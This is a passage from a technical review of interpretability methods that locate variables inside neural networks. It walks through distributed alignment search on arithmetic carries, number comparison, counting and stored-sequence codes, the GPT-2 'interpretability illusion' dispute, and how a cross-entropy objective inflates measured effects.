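The held-out scores correspond to one success in 64 for the fine-tuned version and eight in 64 for the finished one. The baseline is close to zero, not 50%, because every swap should change the answer. The finished model's 12.5% may therefore reflect a weak effect, but neither intervention controls the carry. In the fine-tuned version, the swap damaged other digits in more than a third of the pairs.

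### Does half a layer localise anything?

Even if the swaps had worked, a region of 2,137 dimensions would do little to narrow down the carry's location, because it covers more than half of the layer. A randomly chosen region of this size already transfers, on average, about 52% of the difference between base and source along any direction, so it would move the carry about halfway from 0 to 1. A perfect score would still show that the region contains enough information to change the carry, but localising the carry would require showing that a much smaller region also works, or that other regions of the same size do not.

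The subspace's size may not reflect anything about the model. If the search started with half of the 4,096 dimensions, or 2,048, it moved the boundary by only 89 dimensions in one case and 54 in the other. The data also constrained the result only weakly. Choosing a 2,137-dimensional subspace involves 2,137 × 1,959, or about 4.2 million, free parameters, and the search had only 1,024 pairs to set them.

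Dalton leaves open the possibility that the carry is present. It may be spread over several tokens or layers, or have a non-linear code, and the search might have used the wrong place, settings or algorithm. A second experiment makes it less likely that the search failed only because it missed the right subspace. Dalton patched the whole state of the eight tokens before the target column, at layer 27, and none of the 64 pairs gave the complete predicted answer. The other digits stayed the same in 92% of cases, so the patching did not simply break the calculation.

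The model may also read the carry from its own written working. Changing the activations at one position would then have little effect, because later tokens could still attend to the text that states the original carry. Dalton tested this by blocking attention to parts of the text. Blocking the statement that applies a carry disrupted the calculation about as much as blocking a random statement. In the finished model, blocking both this statement and the one before it, which usually computes the carry, caused significantly more disruption than blocking a random pair. The model can apparently recover the carry from one statement when the other is missing. However, blocking both also changed other digits, so the effect may not be specific to the carry.

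### Which of two numbers is larger

Comparing numbers gave a much clearer result. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose residual stream has 3,584 dimensions. They asked the model to complete sentences such as "The maximum of 12 and 61 is", and it was correct for every pair of different two-digit numbers.

The researchers used DAS to look for a single direction in layer 13 that carries the size of the first number. In one swap, the base prompt has the numbers 12 and 61, and the source prompt has 99 and 61. After they copied the source's component along the learned direction into the base at the first number, the model answered 12. It treated the first number as the larger one but still copied the digits of its answer from the base prompt. The direction therefore carries a magnitude that the model uses for the comparison,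 but not the digits.

In one fit, a direction learned from 16 examples had an IIA of 1.000 on those examples but only 0.688 on held-out ones. A swap that does nothing would score close to zero here, so 0.688 is still evidence of a real effect. The direction worked on most inputs but partly overfitted the 16 examples. Hindupur and colleagues therefore used 128 examples, and the direction for the first number then reached 0.94 on 400 held-out examples.

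A direction in 3,584 dimensions has 3,583 free parameters, or 224 for each of the 16 examples. With 128 examples there are 28 parameters per example, and in the search for carries there were about 4,100. These ratios are only a rough guide, because activations vary much more along some directions than others, but they explain why a perfect training score on a small fitting set means little.

Hindupur and colleagues also repeated the search from a second starting point. They compared the two directions using the absolute cosine, which ignores their signs.

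| | Absolute cosine | Angle | Held-out IIA, two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit numbers | 0.99 | 8° | 0.94 and 0.94 |
| Three-digit numbers | 0.82 | 35° | 0.86 and 0.80 |

Two random directions in this space would have an absolute cosine of about 0.01, so the two runs in each pair found similar directions. For three-digit numbers, though, about a third of each direction's squared length is perpendicular to the other, even though both directions work fairly well. A list of the coordinates with the largest weights could therefore differ noticeably between the runs. Hindupur and colleagues compared runs only for the first number's direction.

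For the second number, they rejected the direction that DAS found because it partly encoded the result of the comparison. The swaps can't easily separate the number from the result, since replacing the second number also changes which number is larger. They instead used the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most.

### A curved code that the model reads along a line

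The activations for different numbers form a curve when plotted along their main directions of variation. Other researchers have described such curves in detail, including helices for numbers, and have suggested that models compute with their shape. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that Qwen largely uses a straight line through this space to compare numbers. The position along the line rises roughly with the logarithm of the number, which is enough to decide which of two numbers is larger. Hindupur and colleagues limit their conclusion to ordered quantities that do not wrap around. In modular addition, the largest number is next to zero, so a line would put these neighbours at opposite ends.

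Their account of the whole comparison combines rotated directions with individual neurons. An attention head in layer 14 copies the first number's magnitude to the position of the second. At that position, each magnitude has its own direction. The two directions are almost perpendicular (their cosine is −0.08) and span a plane. Copying both components changes the model's answer almost as reliably as copying the full plane.

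MLP neurons then read this plane. In layer 14, some neurons compare the numbers only within a limited range, and others detect the range. Neurons in layer 15 combine these results, and some are positive whenever the second number is larger and negative otherwise. Hindupur and colleagues identified 12 important neurons among the 37,888 in the two layers. Copying the plane had much less effect when they held these 12 at their original values. The neurons in layer 15 write the result back to the residual stream along a single direction.

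The magnitudes therefore lie in a rotated subspace, but single neurons come close to representing "the second number is larger". This is consistent with MLP neurons having a privileged basis. Neurons other than these 12 may also be involved. The interventions show that these directions and neurons can change the answer, but Hindupur and colleagues do not claim that the model needs them. The evidence for comparing three numbers is weaker. Swaps rarely changed the answer, so they had to measure how far each swap moved the scores of the candidate answers.

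### Networks that count

A count is also an ordered quantity, but a network has to update it at every step. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained small networks to reproduce a quantity between 1 and 20. Each network reads a series of tokens, then a trigger token, and has to produce one response token for each token in the series before it stops. No token in the training data stands for a particular number, and the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17 appear only in the tests.

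They compared the networks with several programs. The simplest has two variables, Count and Phase. Count goes up with each token before the trigger and down with each response, while Phase records whether the trigger has appeared. Another program keeps separate counts for the two phases and stops when they are equal. Suppose the base has read three tokens and the trigger, then produced one response, so its Count is 2. If we copy in a Count of 5 from a source and leave Phase unchanged, the network should produce five more responses.

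Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and carry a hidden state forward, learned a single count of this kind. Grant and colleagues found it in subspaces of the hidden state rather than in individual neurons. They call such a variable "graded" because it behaves partly like a continuous quantity and not like a set of separate symbols. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) learns a rotation for each of two networks so that an experimenter can copy a variable from one network into the other.

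The quality of the alignment varied widely between versions of the task that differ only in which tokens they use, and DAS failed on some of them. Grant and colleagues therefore also tried general linear maps, which can stretch and skew the space as well as rotate it.

Skewing matters if the variables' directions are not perpendicular. Suppose a two-neuron state encodes Count along (1, 0) and Phase along (0.6, 0.8). The base has a Count of 2 and a Phase of 1, so its state is (2.6, 0.8). The source has a Count of 5 and a Phase of 0, so its state is (5, 0).

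- Copying the component along (1, 0) gives (5, 0.8). Phase is still 1, but Count is 4.4, which rounds to 4.
- Copying the component along (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the direction for Phase, gives (4.52, −0.64). Count is now 5, but Phase is −0.8.
- A linear map that turns the state into the coordinates Count and Phase lets us replace 2 with 5 and leave Phase at 1. The result is (5.6, 0.8), which is correct.

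No rotation can do this exactly, even though both variables have a perfectly linear code. A low IIA from DAS may therefore be due to the requirement that subspaces be perpendicular.

The shallow transformers in the study solved the same task by recomputing the total from the earlier tokens at each step, rather than keeping a running count. In effect, they added 1 for each token before the trigger and subtracted 1 for each response. Grant and colleagues prove that transformers with too few attention layers have to use solutions like this, which don't depend on a state carried from step to step. If an experimenter changes the total at one step, such a network recomputes it from the tokens at the next step.

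## Stored sequences in recurrent networks

A recurrent network that memorises a list has to carry several tokens and their order in one hidden state, whereas a network that counts only has to carry a number. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained networks of different sizes to memorise lists. DAS could not locate any of the stored tokens in the smallest networks, although they recalled almost every list.

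### The repeat task

Each network reads one to nine random tokens from a set of 30, followed by a token that marks the end of the list. It must then output the list in the same order. It receives each token it outputs as its next input.

The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), which have a single hidden state h. At each step, a GRU computes a candidate value u and a gate z for every neuron, and then sets

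h(new) = (1 − z) × h(old) + z × u.

Csordás and colleagues trained five GRUs at each of six sizes on a million lists. Each neuron in a GRU has a gate that overwrites its value when near 1 and preserves it when near 0. A GRU can't look back at its input, so everything it recalls has to pass through the hidden state at the end of the list. That state is therefore the place to search for the stored list, whereas in a larger model, deciding where to search is often the hardest choice.

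### Subspaces for tokens and for pairs

Csordás and colleagues first guessed that each position in the list has its own linear subspace. They used a version of DAS that learns a rotation and assigns each rotated coordinate to one position or to none, so they did not have to fix the subspace sizes in advance. For example, if the base list is X D Y C and the source list is B Q A R, copying the subspaces for positions 1 and 3 from the source should make the network write the target list, B D A C. A swap counts as correct only if the network writes the whole list correctly, so the baseline is close to zero.

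This worked for the two largest sizes but failed almost completely below 256 neurons. The next guess was that the subspaces hold pairs of neighbouring tokens, such as BD, DA and AC. Pairs would help with recall, because a network that has just written D could find the pair that starts with D and write its second token. Pairs alone can't explain recall, since the networks also recall lists in which a token occurs twice. To change one token, the experimenter has to replace both pairs that contain it.

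The pair hypothesis explained the networks with 256 neurons and about half of the swaps at 128, but not the smallest networks. Csordás and colleagues then looked at the gates and found that in a network with 1,024 neurons, they close sharply and at different times, which freezes different groups of neurons on different tokens. In a network with 64 neurons, all the gates close gradually and together. This gradual closing suggested a third hypothesis, that each new token enters the state at a smaller magnitude than the one before.

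| Neurons | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists recalled correctly | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subspaces for single tokens | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Subspaces for pairs | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Magnitude edit | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

According to the paper's introduction, networks with 128 neurons, like the larger ones, store tokens in position-specific subspaces. For single tokens, the scores support this only at 512 and 1,024 neurons. The gates of the largest network suggest that each position's subspace aligns with a separate group of neurons, but Csordás and colleagues did not test this by copying neurons without a rotation.

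### Order as magnitude

Csordás and colleagues call the small networks' code an onion representation, because the network recovers the tokens by peeling off one layer after another. They built a toy model of it, in which the scale shrinks by a factor of 0.4 at each position:

1. The model adds the first token's vector to the state at full size, the second at 0.4, the third at 0.16, and so on.
2. At recall, the output layer picks the token whose direction dominates. This is the first token, because all the later scales together add up to less than 0.67.
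3. The model receives this token as its next input and subtracts its vector from the state.
4. The second token now dominates, and the process repeats.

A token has the same direction wherever it occurs in the list, and only its magnitude encodes its position. The direction that separates A from B therefore separates them at all positions at once.

A small example with two neurons, two tokens and two positions shows the consequence. Token A is the vector (1, 0), token B is (0, 1), and the two positions have scales of 1 and 0.4.

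| List | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A A | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| A B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B A | 0.4 | 1 | −0.6 |
| B B | 0 | 1.4 | −1.4 |

At recall, the network outputs A if neuron 1 is larger than neuron 2 and B otherwise, subtracts that token's vector, and compares the neurons again to choose the second token. The output depends only on neuron 1 minus neuron 2. It is A A if this difference is above 1, A B if it is between 0 and 1, B A if it is between −1 and 0, and B B if it is below −1.

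Changing the first token from A to B moves the state by (−1, 1). Changing the second moves it by (−0.4, 0.4), which is the same direction. Any swap therefore transfers the same fraction f of the difference, whichever token caused it. Copying either neuron alone gives f = 0.5, copying both gives f = 1, and other directions give values from 0 to 1. Suppose we want to replace only the first token:

- With base A A and source B B, the output should be B A. The new difference is 1.4 − 2.8f, which has to be negative, so f must be greater than 0.5.
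- With base A A and source A B, the output should stay A A. The new difference is 1.4 − 0.8f, which has to be greater than 1, so f must be less than 0.5.

No rotation can meet both conditions, even though the rounding at recall tolerates small errors. Over all sixteen pairs of base and source, the best direction reaches an IIA of 62.5%, compared with 50% for a swap that does nothing. A general linear map, which could separate Count from Phase in the counting example, doesn't help here because it also has to treat parallel changes the same way.

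### In what sense the code is non-linear

The state in this example is a sum of vectors, which is how Elhage and colleagues define a linear representation. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes this property from linear accessibility, which means a linear probe can recover each feature. The onion code has only the first property. Along the line from A A to B B, the second token alternates A, B, A, B, so no single threshold can recover it.

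McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) describe a more general scheme, the tensor product representation, in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. It gives each token and each position a vector, multiplies every entry of the token's vector by every entry of its position's vector, and adds up the resulting matrices across the list. If the position vectors are linearly independent, a linear procedure can recover every token exactly. The toy onion code doesn't meet this condition, because its position vectors are the single numbers 1 and 0.4, which are multiples of each other.

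*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all features as linear directions, from a weak version, that they represent some features this way. The onion code contradicts only the strong version.

### Editing one layer of the onion

Since no subspace holds a single position, Csordás and colleagues wrote the change into the state directly. To replace the token at position j, they computed

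h′ = h + s(j) × (E[new] − E[old]), with s(j) = gγʲ + βj + b.

E contains one vector for each token. The scale s(j) has a separate value for every neuron. Training fits E, g, γ, β and b while the GRU stays frozen. In the two-neuron example, changing the first token of A A to B adds 1 × (−1, 1) and gives (0.4, 1), the code for B A. Changing the second token instead adds 0.4 × (−1, 1) and gives (1, 0.4), the code for A B.

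In networks with 64 neurons, the edit produced the right list in 87% of cases, compared with 1% for pair subspaces. Extra flexibility does not explain the difference, because the edit has 2,176 adjustable numbers at that size, about as many as the 2,016 free parameters of a rotation alone. When Csordás and colleagues removed the exponential decay by fixing γ and β at 1, accuracy fell to 21%.

The edit inserts the token's learned vector, whereas an interchange intervention copies whatever the network computed in a source run. The edit therefore tests a more specific hypothesis than an ordinary swap does. Csordás and colleagues show that it is still equivalent to a swap in a non-linear coordinate system, where a probe first decodes the list and each token then becomes a separate coordinate block.

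### Larger networks and a control

The magnitude edit also works in the large networks, which have linear subspaces. As a control, Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs that receive only a blank token during recall. They say these networks can't learn an onion code without their own output as input.

| Neurons, no output fed back | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspaces for single tokens | 0.06 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
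| Subspaces for pairs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Magnitude edit | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

With 256 or more neurons, the edit scores at least as high in these networks as in the original ones, so a high score at those sizes is not evidence of an onion code. The edit can reproduce the effect of gates that close at different positions because each neuron has its own scale. At 48 and 64 neurons, the edit scores far higher in the original networks, and its success clearly supports the onion code only at these two sizes.

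The control also shows that lack of space can't be the only reason the small networks use magnitudes. Csordás and colleagues point out that a linear code needs a direction for every combination of token and position, while an onion code needs only one for each token. But the control networks with 64 neurons recalled every list and stored pairs in linear subspaces, so a linear code does fit into 64 dimensions. The feedback during recall also matters, because it makes a more compact code usable.

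An onion code gives access to a list only from one end, so it is little use for tasks that need the tokens in arbitrary order. Csordás and colleagues suspect that similar codes could arise in transformers, which also compress many features into a limited space, but they did not test this.

### From onion to spiral

Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, looked for the onion code in an LSTM, a recurrent network with two state vectors. The network had learned to repeat the 30,000 most common English words, one speech sound at a time. Each sound changed the state less than the previous one did. In three untrained networks, the size of the change stayed about the same, so the trained network had learned this decay.

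However, the same sound changed the state in similar directions at neighbouring positions but in almost perpendicular directions at distant ones. Momeni and colleagues therefore proposed a spiral code, in which the sound's vector shrinks and rotates with each further position. The table compares edits that replace one sound in a word.

| Result of the edit | Subspaces, one position | Subspaces, two positions | Onion | Spiral |
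|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented word | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Real word | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

Adding the rotation to a purely decaying scale raised accuracy from 0.64 to 0.72. An edit with a separately learned scale for each position reached 0.78, compared with 0.73 for the spiral. These results all come from a single trained network.

The low subspace scores depend partly on the test. When the words before and after the edit were both real, the subspaces reached 0.57 and 0.70, while the onion and spiral edits exceeded 0.99. The subspace method also needs a third word as its source. Momeni and colleagues filled the rest of that word with random sounds, which the network may encode less reliably.

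A spiral can lie anywhere between the two codes found in the GRUs. It becomes an onion if the vectors don't rotate from one position to the next, and a set of position-specific subspaces if each position rotates them into new, perpendicular dimensions. Momeni and colleagues suggest testing whether the angle of rotation grows with the size of the network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews related work on recurrent networks that have to output what they received a few steps earlier. In a linear network of this kind, every step applies the same matrix to the whole state, so the direction of a stored item depends on how many steps ago the network received it.

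### Interpreting a failed search

A low DAS score can mean that the variable is absent, that the experimenter chose the wrong site or subspace size, or that the network encodes the variable nonlinearly. The search may also have missed a good subspace, as it did in the equality network.

Patching the whole state from a source run tests whether a site could hold the variable. If the patch does not carry the source's value into the output, patching a subspace at that site will not either. Testing the wrong site can miss a code entirely. In Momeni and colleagues' LSTM, their most flexible edit succeeded 89% of the time on the cell state and never on the hidden state. A successful whole-state patch is less conclusive, because it also works when the network has already merged the variable with others.

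After varying the subspace size, an experimenter can run the same search on a comparable network known to use a linear code. The GRUs without feedback serve as this control. At 64 neurons, the search for pairs scored 0.95 on the control, so its score of 0.01 on the original networks is informative. At 48 neurons, it scored only 0.18 on the control, which makes its failure on the original networks of that size harder to interpret.

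The code may also be linear but skewed, as in the example with Count and Phase. When Grant and colleagues trained counting GRUs with the same token before and after the trigger, rotations gave a fairly low IIA for these two variables, but general linear maps gave one above 95%. General linear maps also exceeded 95% for the rival program with two separate counts, so a high IIA from such a map is weaker evidence of which algorithm the network follows. A linear probe can also detect a skewed code, because its directions need not be perpendicular, and it takes less compute. A skewed linear code is unlikely in the 64-neuron GRUs of Csordás and colleagues, because linear probes recovered the whole list only 1% of the time, compared with 89% in the networks without feedback.

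Telling a non-linear code from an absent variable is harder, because a more flexible probe may also fail. A small feed-forward network recovered only 4% of the lists from the same 64-neuron states, although the GRU recalls 97% of them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* shows that flexible alignment maps have the opposite problem, since they can fit an algorithm the network does not use.

The onion hypothesis is more convincing because it specifies a particular code and makes predictions beyond the score of one intervention. If the network removes one token at a time from its state, a decoder should need its previous outputs as input. Csordás and colleagues tested this by training new GRU decoders on the 64-neuron states. The decoders recovered 98% of the lists with this feedback and 25% without it.

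## A copying network where a learned direction uses an idle neuron

DAS can fail even when a network holds the information, as the stored lists show, but it can also succeed with a direction that the network does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a minimal example, a linear network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden neurons take the values (x, 0, x), and the output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is 0 × x + 2 × 0 + 1 × x = x.

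Neuron 1 copies the input but has no effect on the output, because its outgoing weight is zero. Makelov and colleagues call its direction causally disconnected. Neuron 2 could change the output, but its activation is zero for every input, so they call its direction dormant. Only neuron 3 carries the input to the output.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. The table shows what happens when we copy different parts of the hidden state.

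| Part copied | Hidden state after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 lies halfway between the axes of neurons 1 and 2. The source and the base differ along it only because neuron 1 differs, but swapping their components along it adds 2 to both neurons. The change in neuron 1 has no effect on the output, while the change in neuron 2 is doubled, so the output rises from 1 to 5. The same happens for every pair of inputs, so this direction and neuron 3 both get a perfect score, and the DAS objective doesn't favor either one. If DAS returned this direction, the diagonal of the projection matrix would be (0.5, 0.5, 0). That would assign the variable equally to neuron 1, which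 doesn't affect the output, and neuron 2, which is zero for every input, and give no weight to neuron 3, which carries the variable.

### A rotation exchanges the two directions

Makelov and colleagues note that the labels in this example depend on the coordinate system. They describe the same hidden layer with three other perpendicular axes:

- d₁ = (1, 1, 0)/√2
- d₂ = (−1, 1, −2)/√6
- d₃ = (−1, 1, 1)/√3

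In these coordinates, the hidden state is (0.71x, −1.22x, 0) and the output weights are (1.41, 0, 1.73). The first coordinate carries the input to the output, the second is disconnected, and the third is dormant. The old neuron 3 is now the vector (0, −0.82, 0.58), a mixture of the disconnected and dormant coordinates, so it looks like the misleading direction.

The hidden layer has no activation function, so neither set of axes is privileged. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial here and use the network only to explain the mechanism. They argue that the distinction is meaningful in real transformers, where a similar rotation would have to mix MLP neurons with the residual stream. They consider such mixtures poor units of explanation because attention heads and MLPs seem to do different kinds of work.

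### A learned direction in GPT-2

The main example from a real model is GPT-2 small completing sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The right answer is Mary, the name that occurs only once. According to an earlier analysis by Wang and colleagues, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record at the last token whether the repeated name came first or second in the first sentence. Heads in layers 9 to 11 read this position signal and copy the other name.

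Makelov and colleagues used DAS to search the 3,072 neurons of the layer 8 MLP for a single direction that carries the position signal. This MLP lies between the heads that write the signal and those that read it, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little. The prompts in each pair differed only in the order of the two names in the first sentence, so a successful swap should make the model prefer the repeated name.

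The main score is the percentage by which a swap reduces the log-odds of the right name over the repeated one. Without a swap, these log-odds average about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. A reduction of 100% makes the two names equally likely on average, and a larger reduction makes the repeated name more likely.

| Part copied | Reduction in log-odds | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
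| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of it that the output weights read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The part of it that the name-copying heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying activations along the learned MLP direction removes almost half of the log-odds, while copying the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens the right answer. The MLP writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 of its 3,072 dimensions have no effect on anything later. These dimensions form the null space of the output weights, and the directions perpendicular to them form the row space. The learned direction has a component of length 0.65 in the null space and one of length 0.75 in the row space. Makelov and colleagues prove that an equal mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction,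 with about 0.71 of each, has the strongest effect.

They then copied only the row-space part, and the reduction fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. The two name orders also differ much more clearly along the null-space part than along the row-space part. Both results match the mechanism in the copying network, although the row-space part is only approximately dormant. The test prompts used new names, objects, places and sentence templates, so the direction was not specific to the training prompts. Subspaces of 100 dimensions behaved the same way.

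Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in any MLP that lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The output weights can produce any change in the residual stream, so some combination of neurons must be able to affect the answer. The MLP also reads the residual stream, so its neurons differ between the two name orders, and part of this difference falls in the null space. Combining these two directions is enough to produce one of the expected kind. They found one with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect does not depend on anything the MLP has learned.

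The same pattern appeared when GPT-2 XL recalled facts. Changing the activation along a learned direction could change the completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" from Paris to Rome, but the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the direction's null-space part or copied the whole MLP. They also showed that editing a fact through a small change to an MLP's weights is nearly equivalent to intervening on such a direction, so an edit can succeed in a layer that does not store the fact.

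### A positive case in the residual stream

DAS also found a direction for the name position in the residual stream after layer 8, and Makelov and colleagues consider this one faithful to the model's computation. Unlike an MLP, which is a side branch, this site cannot be bypassed by later components at the last token, because every earlier component adds its output to the same vector.

The three main name-copying heads read a 192-dimensional subspace of the residual stream. The learned direction has 91% of its length in that subspace, compared with about 50% for a random direction, and removing the part outside it lowered the direction's effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%. The learned direction also has a cosine of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts these heads' attention between the two names, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. The heads in layers 7 and 8 that produce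 the position signal also write along the learned direction.

These checks depend on earlier work by Wang and colleagues, which identified the heads that write and read the signal. In a less familiar task, an experimenter could still run DAS on the residual stream, as the paper advises, but would have no independent account to compare the result with.

### The reply

The developers of DAS accept the algebra but reject the conclusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, show that the row-space test can also reject neuron 3 of the copying network, the direction that Makelov and colleagues regard as obviously faithful. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the row space is the line along this vector. The axis of neuron 3 splits into

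(0, 0, 1) = (0, 0.4, 0.2) + (0, −0.4, 0.8),

where the first part lies in the row space and the second in the null space. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, the hidden states differ by (4, 0, 4). The difference has a component of 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 along the first part, so the swap adds 0.8 × (0, 0.4, 0.2) = (0, 0.32, 0.16) to the hidden state. The output rises by 0.8 to 1.8, whereas copying all of neuron 3 raises it by 4 to 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so neuron 3 counts as an illusion by this test.

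The 20% figure depends on leaving the row-space part at its length of 0.45, whereas a swap along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1. Wu and colleagues mention in a footnote that the original code rescales the part to length 1, and they expect this to make the loss larger. Rescaling instead removes the loss, because the swap then adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) and the output is 5.

Rescaling does not fix the test, because the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 then passes too. The output is a single number, so the row space has only one dimension, and every direction with a nonzero component in it gives the same result after rescaling. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as neuron 3. Neither version of the test can identify the faithful direction in the copying network. In GPT-2's MLP, the row space has 768 dimensions, so the test can distinguish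 more cases there.

Wu and colleagues attribute the problem to the geometry of the hidden states. In the copying network, these states vary along the line (1, 0, 1), which need not be perpendicular to the null space. The same is true in larger models, so they expect the phenomenon to be common, but they don't consider it an illusion. They compare the network to the formula x − x + x, which computes x by copying it in two ways. On this reading, the direction through neurons 1 and 2 carries a second copy of the input, which another direction normally cancels.

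Makelov and colleagues had considered this possibility for GPT-2. They thought it unlikely that strong signals often cancel almost exactly, and even less likely that every MLP between two communicating components contains such a pair. They argued only from plausibility, and acknowledged that a particular MLP could still be involved.

The other dispute concerns the size of the GPT-2 effect. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of the answers, while the model solves about 91% of the prompts, so Wu and colleagues think the search failed to find any relevant structure. They also object to measuring the change in log-odds as a percentage. If a model's probability for one name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, its log-odds would fall by about 50%, but its answer would not change. GPT-2 starts from much higher odds, however. Reducing its average log-odds by 46.7% lowers the odds from 33 to 1 to about 6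 to 1, which is a substantial shift even though the right name remains more likely. Makelov and colleagues add that several components usually share such a signal, and three with this effect would reliably flip the answer.

Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiment on facts, which fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer, so its success is weak evidence of where the model stores the fact.

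In their own GPT-2 runs, DAS reached an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP's neurons. It reached 48% on the combined output of the layer's attention heads, but only about 0% on each head alone and less than 20% on the two most important heads together. The name position therefore seems to be spread across attention heads as well as coordinates. Both groups conclude that the layer 8 MLP normally carries little of this signal. They disagree about whether the learned direction is a misleading success or a failed search.

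### The parts add up to the whole

Copying the whole state provides a reference for such disputes because it involves no training, so the network itself produces the effect at that site. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) calls a learned effect inflated when it is larger than the effect of copying the whole state at the same site.

Let Δ be the difference between the source and base states, and let w be the gradient of the output with respect to the state. To first order, copying the component along a unit vector d changes the output by

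effect(d) = (w · d)(d · Δ).

The first factor is how strongly the output responds to movement in that direction, and the second is how far the swap moves the state along it. For any complete set of perpendicular directions, the effects of swapping along each one add up to w · Δ, the first-order effect of copying the whole state.

In the copying network, w is (0, 2, 1), and Δ is (1, 0, 1) if the source exceeds the base by 1.

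| Direction d | w · d | d · Δ | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | +1 |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | −1.41 | 0.71 | −1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Whole state | | | +1 |

The network is linear, so the effects add exactly. Copying neurons 1 and 2 together has no effect because the effects along their two diagonal directions cancel. Along the neuron axes, the effects are 0, 0 and +1, which add up to the same total.

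Copying part of the state can therefore change the output more than copying all of it, but only if the remaining parts move the output back. For a single base-source pair, the largest effect of any direction is ½(w · Δ + |w| |Δ|), where the bars denote lengths. In the copying network this is ½(1 + √10), or 2.08 times the effect of the whole state. The direction with this effect is roughly (0.44, 0.55, 0.71), halfway between w and Δ. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, copying along this direction would give an output of about 9.3, although the source gives 5.

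### How the objective inflates effects

The usual loss for DAS, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the network assigns more probability to the target answer. A direction that pushes the output further than the source state would can therefore have a lower loss than one that reproduces the source's effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the consequences on 90 tasks and 14 models, from 124 million to 32 billion parameters, mostly with one-dimensional subspaces.

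They began with the final state from which the model computes its answer. Copying this whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. Cross-entropy DAS exceeded that effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model, with medians for each model ranging from 1.64 to 3.00 times that effect. When they changed only the loss, to a squared error whose target was the effect of replacing the input, directions trained from the same starting points had effects a median of 3.0% away from that target.

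For tasks with two possible answers, the angle θ between w and the average Δ can be used before any training to predict the largest possible effect. The predicted effect is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of the whole state. The median angle was 79.7 degrees, which gives a factor of about 3.3. For models that do not cap their output scores, the predictions differed from the largest effects found by a median of 2.1% to 5.6%, depending on the model.

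An excess could also arise because a second feature changes along with the variable. In some of the tasks, the source replaces a singular noun with a different plural noun. If the change of noun pushed the answer back, a direction for number alone could rightly have a larger effect than the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated these tasks with the same noun in both sentences, and the excess remained about as large.

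At earlier layers, they tested 18,221 sites in six small models. Cross-entropy DAS significantly exceeded whole-state patching at 16,489 of them, or about 90%. Much of the excess arose because the swap changed how strongly later tokens attended to the site. When they froze the attention patterns at their base values, 58% of the total excess disappeared, while whole-state patching kept 90% of its total effect. The first-order theory is less reliable at these layers, where at least one learned direction exceeded its predicted maximum at 4,894 sites.

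Changing the loss also helped less at these sites when the target was the effect of replacing the whole input. A single site often produces only a small part of that effect, so the effect of patching the learned directions still exceeded that of whole-state patching, by a median of 9% of the input's total effect, compared with 11% for cross-entropy. Most of the excess disappeared when the target was the effect of whole-state patching at the same site.

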